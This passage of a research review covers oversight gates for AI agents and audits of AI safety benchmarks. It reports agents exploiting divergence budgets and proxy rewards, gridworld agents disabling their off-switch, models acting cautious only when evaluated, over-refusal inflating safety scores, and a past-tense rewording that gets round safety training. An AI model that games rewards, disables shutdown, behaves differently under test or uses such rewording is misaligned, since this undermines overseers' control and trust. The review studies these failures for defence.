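Operators rarely have the trusted policy itself, so they limit divergence from a model trained to predict what trusted people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can remove the guarantee. If trusted people never take an action and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the model is still an excellent imitation by the usual measure. But a limit of 0.1 nats of divergence from the model lets an AI take the action up to 1.2% of the time, and an AI that does so has infinite divergence from the trusted people's policy.

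A good imitator should give some probability to things people never do, because its data don't cover every situation. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event happens, such as the first invoice in a new currency, and then predicts whatever maximises the agent's reward. Because the event has never happened, the data fit both programs equally well.

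If the second program is k bits longer than the first, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻ᵏ times the first's weight. An agent can then switch to maximising reward after the event while deviating by only about 0.69k nats. The extra length depends on how simple the event and the reward function are, and on a number tied to the reward the agent aims for, but not on how safe the trusted people are. Even 500 extra bits would add only about 350 nats of deviation, which a limit of 0.1 nats per word-piece allows within 3,500 word-pieces.

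More training data would help if it used up the simple events, but it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral, as the reference. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral also played the student, and the agent earned reward for each student reply that a separate model rated as positive. Conversations were 256 word-pieces long, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

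With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a middling score of 0.5. Most of the deviation came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation has gone silent. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of them and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

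The larger budget also looks strict as an average, at less than 0.1 nats per word-piece. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the total, empty turns became no rarer, and at 20 nats they became more common. They sensibly advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average.

Silence is poor teaching, but it isn't catastrophic. In the experiment, a trained agent used a small deviation budget to behave in a way that real teachers hardly ever would. The experiment leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to being the best way to earn reward.

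Other distances aren't necessarily better. Total variation distance is the share of probability that differs between two policies. Under a limit of 1%, an agent could take an action 1% of the time that the trusted policy never takes, whereas a finite KL limit would forbid that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

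Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models assign probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.05 to deleting a file, the imitator assigns 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model, any KL limit around the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same limit around the trusted people. The requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, so the researchers couldn't test it.

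### Limiting the situations a system reaches

A series of small changes in behaviour can lead to a very different situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. Its proxy reward (the imperfect reward used in training) puts weight on the cost of insulin, so the controller learns to give slightly less than the trusted policy would each time, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

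Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time that it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when something rare becomes common. For a single action that goes from probability q to p, it is

χ² = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

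Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million action to 1.2% gives a KL divergence of 0.1 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 140. A chi-squared limit of 0.1 would keep that probability to about 0.03%.

With this measure they prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, G its gain in true reward, and r the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy. Each gain is in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Then

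G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the new policy might be worse than the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can give such a bound.

They trained agents in several simulations and recorded the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that worked best.

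| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the trusted policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps. The glucose result is the most relevant to harm, because the true reward in that task reflects the patient's health. The KL penalty on actions and the occupancy penalty both prevented the agent from doing much worse than the trusted policy, but only the occupancy penalty let it do better.

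Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which an operator usually can't see. Their theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r, and estimating r requires a record of the true reward under the trusted policy, which for a gate means a count of harm. The bound also applies to the average, so it doesn't rule out one very harmful action among many good ones. The occupancy of a large system has no simple formula, so a second neural network has to estimate the divergence.

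For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, limiting deviation in occupancy is the same as limiting deviation in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two limits to differ as language models use tools over many steps, which is the setting where gates matter.

### Limiting changes to the world

A new job may have no trusted policy to imitate. An alternative reference is what the world would be like if the agent did nothing. An idle coding agent leaves an energy grid as its human operators run it, as Marklund and colleagues point out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

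total reward = task reward − β × deviation(current state, baseline state)

The designer has to choose a baseline and a way of measuring deviation from it. Relative reachability measures how many options the agent has closed off. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, with 1 for immediately and 0 for never. Then

deviation = average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

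Suppose the agent could eventually reach all ten possible states from the baseline. If delays don't matter, pushing a box into a corner that puts four states out of reach scores 0.4, and pushing it sideways so that one is out of reach scores 0.1. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives both moves the maximum penalty of 1. It also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

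Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure options by what the agent could still achieve. They give it a set of auxiliary goals and calculate Qᵢ, the most reward it could collect for goal i after a given action. The penalty is

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Suppose the attainable values for three goals are 10, 6 and 4 if the AI does nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 if it takes an action. The sizes of the changes add up to 4, out of a do-nothing total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.13, so the action is worth taking only if its reward exceeds that. The goals need not relate to what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their test.

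Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares, each designed to provoke a particular mistake. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' rooms, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the person eating the sushi counts as a deviation, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty takes the sushi off the belt. An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, avoids this problem because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

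But an inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own work. In another room, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation. A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it.

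| Failure | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a person from eating | Starting-state baseline | Inaction or stepwise inaction baseline |
| Putting the rescued vase back | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
| Causing damage that appears several steps later | Stepwise baseline that looks only one step ahead | Predict several steps of inaction after each choice |
| Treating one broken vase like a hundred | Measuring only whether the baseline is still reachable | Relative reachability or attainable utility, since no baseline helps |
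| Disabling the off-switch | Counting lost options but not gained ones | Count both, and look several steps ahead |
| Spilling coffee in a car that would crash if the agent did nothing | Treating inaction as safe | A better default, such as following the road |

Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility both performed almost perfectly with the stepwise baseline in their three main rooms. Turner and colleagues' full method avoided the mistake in each of their five rooms, while an agent using the original version of relative reachability disabled the off-switch and put the vase back. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to that version's baseline and its way of counting options, and expect it to pass with their own choices for both.

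The off-switch example shows how much can depend on looking ahead. If the agent does nothing, it shuts down after the next step. With Turner and colleagues' settings, a penalty that compares only the immediate effects of disabling the switch measures a change of 1, even though disabling it avoids a loss of 250. Their full method looks nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. A version that learned from experience, without such a model, disabled the switch. Agents using the starting-state baseline left the switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' paper but not in Turner and colleagues'.

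It is easy to provide a perfect model of a room with a few dozen squares. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, and an office computer has far too many states for that, though Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample. The agent's behavior is also sensitive to λ, the strength of the penalty. In Turner and colleagues' rooms, finishing the task ends the episode and removes every other option, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

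The larger difficulty is that closing off options isn't the same as doing harm. Once someone reads a statement the billing agent has sent, the agent can't undo that, whether the reader is the right client or a stranger. Relative reachability gives every lost state the same weight, so it would probably penalise the two cases about equally. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning weights from human feedback, but then someone would again have to judge what matters.

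*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other scoring functions and uses conformal methods to adjust λ while the agent is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is closer to what an operator needs than a fixed λ. However, the adjustment works only if somebody recognises undesirable outcomes, and a low long-run rate offers little protection if a single one is irreversible.

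### Gating on harm itself

A gate can estimate harm directly instead of inferring it from deviation. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues) measures how far the world is from failures defined by the designer, such as a collision or a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. A trained monitor predicts the closest the system will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on. If a proposed action would make failure unavoidable, a fallback policy replaces it with a safer one.

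Pandya and colleagues' approach can catch an affordable purchase that leads to bankruptcy three months later. It also handles cases where blocking is itself dangerous, such as when a car heading for an obstacle must be steered away. In simulated driving, shopping and driver assistance, they report that it was safer than guardrails that only flag and block. But their monitor is a trained approximation, and it protects only against failures that someone has written down.

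*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) deals with uncertainty about how the world works. Its gate considers many theories, each of which gives every action a probability of harm, and updates its confidence in each theory as data arrive. Nobody knows which theory is true. But with probability at least 1 − δ, confidence in the true one never falls below δ times its prior probability, which is the confidence it had at the start. It follows that

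true probability of harm ≤ max over theories (confidence × probability of harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

Suppose δ is 5% and the true theory had a prior of 1%. The denominator is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. If the largest product comes from a theory to which the gate assigns a probability of 0.1%, and under which the action has a 1% chance of causing harm, the bound is 0.00001 / 0.0005, or 2%. A gate with a threshold of 1% would block the action because of a theory that is almost certainly false.

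An alternative is to keep only the theories that remain plausible enough and use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. This resembles Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator, and it likewise requires the plausibility cut-off to be below δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

The bound applies to every action at every step, so an agent can't weaken it by searching thousands of actions for one that passes. No deviation score in the earlier sections has that property. A gate of this kind could also allow the billing agent's harmless first message and block a routine statement to a client whose email a thief controls, if the data make the theft plausible.

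These advantages depend on strong assumptions. The true theory has to be among those the gate considers, and the operator needs a lower limit on that theory's prior. If that limit is one in a million instead of 1%, every product has to be 10,000 times smaller to give the same bound, and the gate will block far more. The theories also have to share a definition of harm chosen in advance. Finally, the proof assumes exact Bayesian updating, which is impossible for theories rich enough to describe an office or a bank. A neural network could approximate it, but an agent that searches hard enough might find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

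## What have audits of AI safety scores found about their validity?

Audits have found that AI safety scores usually measure something narrower than safety, and that few people have compared the scores with what systems do after release. Most audits are of benchmarks, which give a whole model one score for its responses to a fixed set of prompts, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. A gate has to judge one action at a time, which is harder because errors can't average out as they do over hundreds of prompts.

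### What the reviewers counted

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in what the benchmarks were meant to measure, their tasks and their scoring. They conclude that these problems undermine the claims people make from the scores, and give eight recommendations for designing better benchmarks.

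In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compared 210 safety benchmarks with the standards of safety engineering, where risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how severe it would be.

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 (89%) |
| Tests only risks defined in advance | 170 (81%) |
| Relies mainly or only on pass/fail proportions | 166 (79%) |
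| Tests isolated, single exchanges | 143 (68%) |
| Takes its definitions or measures from an outside framework, regulation or standard | 79 (38%) |
| Distinguishes degrees of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Justifies those degrees | 14 (7%) |

Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity give a principled reason for treating one harm as worse than another. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and describes its counts as indicative.

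Tests of gates have the same gap. ILION's benchmark counts a logic bomb as one attack, just like any other action outside the agent's role.

### From a refusal rate to an exposure

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests in two categories looks equally safe in both, even if users make one kind of request a hundred times as often. Yu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the model's failure rate by how common the requests are:

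exposure frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, and take the shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four results don't match the factors printed beside them, so the last column shows recalculated values for all four.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Exposure, as printed | Exposure, recalculated |
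|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The error probably comes from swapping the shares for violence and sexual content. Multiplying the failure rate for violence by the share for sexual content gives exactly the printed 0.0115, and multiplying the failure rate for sexual content by the share for violence gives 0.0012. If the printed shares are in the right rows, sexual content, not violence, is the most frequent exposure, and it is about six times as frequent as violence. The general argument still holds after the correction, because the refusal rates are all between 80% and 98% while the exposures differ by a factor of about 800.

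The formula assumes that the model refuses real queries as often as benchmark prompts in the same category. That is doubtful, because one label can cover very different requests. Yu and colleagues cite work showing that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" include both operational planning and role-play. The result also counts answers that the model should perhaps have refused, not people harmed.

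A gate's operator can use the same calculation, with the miss rate in place of the failure rate. Suppose a million proposed actions include 1,000 prompt injections and 10 destructive actions. In its benchmark, ILION missed 9% of prompt injections and 43% of destructive actions. At those rates, about 91 injections and 4 destructive actions would get through. The 4 destructive actions could do more damage than the 91 injections, so the operator also needs a measure of severity.

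Yu and colleagues take this further step in an example about copyright. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright prompts (0.6%), the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts (1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), the number of queries a medium-sized platform receives in a year (3.6 million) and the average damages (31,591 dollars). The product is about 13,600 dollars a year, which they round to 10,000. This estimate is probably too high, because the 1% includes jailbreak attempts unrelated to copyright. They present it as a rough illustration, and it is useful because anyone who disagrees with the total can see which of the five numbers to dispute.

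An exposure estimate can also mislead if people read it as a rating of the system. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculation used platform shares of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, a ratio of about 20, so the estimated burden per user was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total burden helps a regulator decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate per conversation.

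### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Stewart and colleagues tested whether a well-known benchmark measures a single attribute they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. They started with four sets of harmful prompts from HELM Safety, Stanford's public leaderboard. Three were too easy to be informative, because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, so they used the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts.

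Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each test-taker, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a prompt with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability (θ) of 1 has a 50% chance of refusing, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If harmful refusal is one attribute, a single θ for each model should predict its responses to all 398 prompts about as well as several abilities would.

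Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. They measured the errors by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual response. The last column converts each log-loss into a typical value of p.

| Abilities assumed for each model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the formula above | 0.470 | 63% |
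| One, also allowing for lucky passes | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: one for each subject area | 0.255 | 77% |

Three abilities clearly predict better than one, but using seven instead of three adds almost nothing. Copyright accounts for much of the difference between one and three. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on requests inside a scenario, but at only 0.451 with ability on copyright. Stewart and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because reproducing a song lyric depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, rather than on whether it recognises a harmful request.

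It is less clear that the remaining prompts measure more than one thing. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, a model with two abilities still predicted better than a model with one, but only slightly, with a log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293. The one-ability model in this comparison didn't allow for lucky passes. On the full set of prompts, allowing for them reduced the log-loss by 0.148, about ten times that gap, so a one-ability model that allowed for them might have closed it. Stewart and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

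They also checked whether models with the same overall ability respond alike regardless of who built them. Comparing 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, they found 13 prompts that equally able models from the two companies passed at different rates. When they matched the models separately on direct, scenario and copyright prompts, only one such prompt remained. Two models can therefore have the same total score while refusing different things. However, the matching used the same prompts it was meant to test, so it may have hidden some real differences between the companies.

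In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 prompts in total, and analysed how the scores of 134 models varied together. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

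HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Suppose a model starts refusing all borderline requests, gains ten points on each of the first two benchmarks and loses ten on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average across the three would rise by about three points, and a reader would conclude that the model had become safer, although it had only started refusing more requests.

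The number of factors is uncertain, since another standard method gives two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors aren't validated constructs. They also give each model a single ability on HarmBench, and Stewart and colleagues' results are evidence against doing so. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 of HarmBench's prompts, about the number left after removing the copyright ones.

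Anyone with a table of which actions several gates blocked could run the same analysis on gates. It would show whether the gates respond to one property of an action or several. Even if it found only one, that property might not be harm, since a single factor would also explain the gates' decisions if they all reacted to unusual vocabulary.

### Safe, capable or simply unable to act

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable overall. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the results of many capability tests into a single measure, which explained around 70% of the differences in models' performance. They calculated how strongly common safety benchmarks correlated with this measure and with the computing power used in training. Many of the safety scores rose with capability, so a developer could report progress on safety after only training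 a larger model. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would also have a low correlation.

A tester can remove the effect of capability with a partial correlation. If x is the safety score, y is the outcome it should predict and z is capability, then

r(x, y without z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

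Suppose a safety score has a correlation of 0.6 with a low rate of incidents. If capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the score and 0.7 with the low rate, the partial correlation between the score and the low rate, controlling for capability, is only 0.09. A general test of knowledge could have provided nearly all the information about incidents that the score did.

Later work suggests that the problem varies between benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four agent benchmarks, using results from up to 22 hosted models. Scores on general knowledge tests correlated with task success, but not consistently with safety. After controlling for knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that both measure something other than capability. However, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two tests overlap in content. The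 same models also ranked differently depending on the benchmark.

That audit includes a simple check that every gate should have to pass, which is to beat a rule that always answers "unsafe". On R-Judge, where models decide whether a recorded agent run was unsafe, this rule beat five of the hosted models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* therefore advises against reporting F1 alone when correctly allowed cases matter. If a fraction π of the test cases are bad, a gate that blocks everything has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). With 80% bad cases, that is 0.89, higher than the 0.85 that ILION achieved on its evenly split benchmark.

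An agent may also avoid harm because it is incompetent. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next tap mattered, such as a page that requires payment before a song can be downloaded. An agent could take the safe action (ask the user), take the unsafe one (pay) or do neither, for example by tapping a blank part of the screen. Of the audits described here, this one comes closest to testing a score for a single action, because it judges one proposed action in its context.

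The table covers four of the eight agents and the 684 moments that software could grade. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Success at ordinary phone tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | No harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 65.2 |
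| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 |

AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19% of cases and mostly did nothing relevant, yet it looks slightly safer than Gemini when judged by harm alone. Tang and colleagues also took the screenshots away from several agents on 200 of the cases. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, which would have counted as a safety improvement if judged by harm alone.

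Across the eight agents, success at ordinary tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.906), but only weakly with choosing safely once an agent did so (0.239). Tang and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. With only eight agents, however, the true value of the weaker correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81. Comparing individual agents gives better evidence. MobileAgent and Claude did about equally well at ordinary tasks, but MobileAgent chose safely in 31% of its relevant actions and Claude in 88%.

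Any sensible action that the researchers hadn't listed in the answer key was graded as useless. They found 98 such actions, all requests for help from the user, among the 2,390 graded as useless. Counting these as safe didn't change the ranking.

A gate's tester has to watch for the same confusion. If an agent is too weak to carry out an attack, few attacks will succeed with the gate on, and the gate will seem to be the reason. In Ray's office tasks, every attack failed even without a gate. Harmlessness that comes from weakness would also disappear when the operator installed a better model. A useful test therefore reports how often the agent does harm without the gate, and how often it completes a task at all.

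### From the test to deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. It says that many benchmarks don't measure the capability they are meant to, that benchmark performance doesn't reliably predict behaviour in use, and that no test before release can cover every way a model might fail. It gives the example of putting a harmful request into the past tense, which has been enough to get round a model's safety training. A gate that reads the text of an action is vulnerable to the same rewording.

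Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the property's full range, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment, settling disagreements by majority vote. No study got a high rating for holding outside the experiment. The team judged the evidence for loss of control to be "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality and direction rather than a probability.

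The grades depend partly on how strict the graders are. Under normal scoring, the evidence on situational awareness (whether a model knows what it is and what circumstances it is in) is rated "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring makes it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The studies also cover only systems released by mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about current ones.

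Uuk and colleagues argue that nobody could responsibly run a test realistic enough to earn a high rating for the most dangerous properties. This limit is less severe for gates. No company will let an agent empty a customer's account to test whether the gate would block it, but companies can count the misdirected emails, wrong refunds and deleted files that already happen.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts made before a model's release with its behaviour afterwards. The researchers note that developers usually choose test prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial, so the failure rate on those prompts may not resemble the rate in ordinary use. They instead take real conversations from a deployed product and have the new model write the replies. They then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often each known kind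 will occur. They report that this generally works better than traditional evaluations. It also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because the prompts come from real users.

A gate's operator could use the same method by running the gate over recorded contexts from the agent's work. This would give realistic base rates and false-block rates, which invented scenarios can't. The test would still predict misbehaviour rather than damage, and it wouldn't show what the agent does after a block. Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots, because someone has to supply what each tool would have returned. *Predicting LLM Safety* describes its results for agents that use tools heavily only as promising.

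Checking a score against deployment also requires records, which are often missing. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) asks whether an evaluation's logs contain enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim is about, including what the agent was permitted to do and what the monitor saw. He scored four sets of logs on twelve fields, and the results ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, although all four looked alike on the surface. None contained enough information to replay a decision under different conditions. The demonstration is small and the scoring system is his own, but the requirement is reasonable, since an auditor who can't see which threshold or permissions applied can't tell whether blocking an action was right.

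Interviews help to explain why so few comparisons exist. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks in companies and universities. Those in industry evaluated their own companies' systems with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Several didn't know whether anybody used the benchmarks they had published. Only one regularly updated his, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because models soon train on published prompts.

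The interviewees also disagreed about what it means when people label harm differently. One, who works on mental health, held several rounds of training and discussion to get psychiatrists to agree. Another thought that disagreement reflects real differences between communities, and that a benchmark should represent those differences. The second view is hard to apply to a gate, which must either allow or stop an action however much people disagree. With only five interviewees, mostly from the researchers' own network, the study can't show how common any of these views is. But if the pattern holds generally, the people who publish the scores have no access to incident records, which are held by companies that don't publish them.

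### What official guidance asks

Official guidance deals mainly with how to run and report a test. NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the draft introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's voluntary practices aim to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, though NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for this "are only beginning to emerge".

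A companion NIST report on uncertainty distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. It recommends using a statistical model to estimate the wider accuracy along with the difficulty of each question. NIST demonstrated this with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, all of them tests of knowledge or reasoning. The distinction also matters for gates such as ILION. Chitan wrote 190 attacks to test it, and another author would have written different ones, so the uncertainty in ILION's catch rate should account for the choice of attacks.

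A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out much of what a gate's builder would want to know. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or evaluations of agents, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. For those evaluations, it refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft.

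Uuk and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess. But by their grading, no existing study of that risk generalises well to deployment. They recommend more realistic test environments, independent evaluators and incident reporting after release.

### What an imperfect score is still good for

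Stewart and colleagues accept that a total that mixes several attributes can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. Ranking also takes few prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three tests of 25 prompts each, less than 2% of their full set. These tests ranked new models almost as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size did nearly as well on two of the three (0.90 and 0.87) but reached only 0.67 on truthfulness. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), also recovered full rankings much more efficiently.

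Short tests make it practical to check a system after every change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether they could detect models that had been instructed to behave with maximum caution because they were being evaluated. When a model was cautious only on certain prompts, its pattern of answers didn't match what its overall ability predicted, and this mismatch revealed it in at least 90% of runs. When it was cautious on every prompt, the pattern looked normal in most runs, but comparing its ability on 40 prompts with its earlier record detected 84% of cases. At the threshold used, the pattern check also flags 10% of honest models. A model trained to avoid detection would probably be harder to catch.

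This defence works less well for a gate, which decides only what the agent does next. Suppose model A refuses 80% of harmful requests and model B refuses 70%, and their responses are independent. On 400 requests, A will almost certainly score higher. On a single request, there is a 24% chance that only A refuses, a 14% chance that only B does and a 62% chance that both do the same thing. A benchmark can therefore rank the two models correctly nearly every time and still be very little help in predicting what either will do next.

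A gate's maker can still use a fixed test to catch regressions. If the test has 200 labelled violations, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% after an update has about an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The operator could return to the old version the same day, even without knowing how much harm either version prevents.

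## How have other fields checked a hand-made score against counted harm?

Road engineers, security teams and doctors also act on simple scores, but in their fields somebody counts the crashes, attacks and deaths. Those counts have supported some scores and discredited others. In one famous trial, drugs killed some patients even though they improved patients' scores.

### Near misses on the road

Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a turning car reaches a spot 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian has left it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

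Both scores measure distance from a crash rather than from normal behaviour, so zero has a physical meaning, unlike any value of a cosine distance.

Engineers use these scores because crashes at any one junction are too rare to study quickly. In *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval*, Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues (2023) examined a change to traffic signals that gives pedestrians a head start over turning cars. They compared post-encroachment times before and after the change, both at junctions that got it and at control junctions that didn't, in case traffic had become calmer everywhere. But the study counts near misses, so its conclusion about safety depends on crashes following the same pattern.

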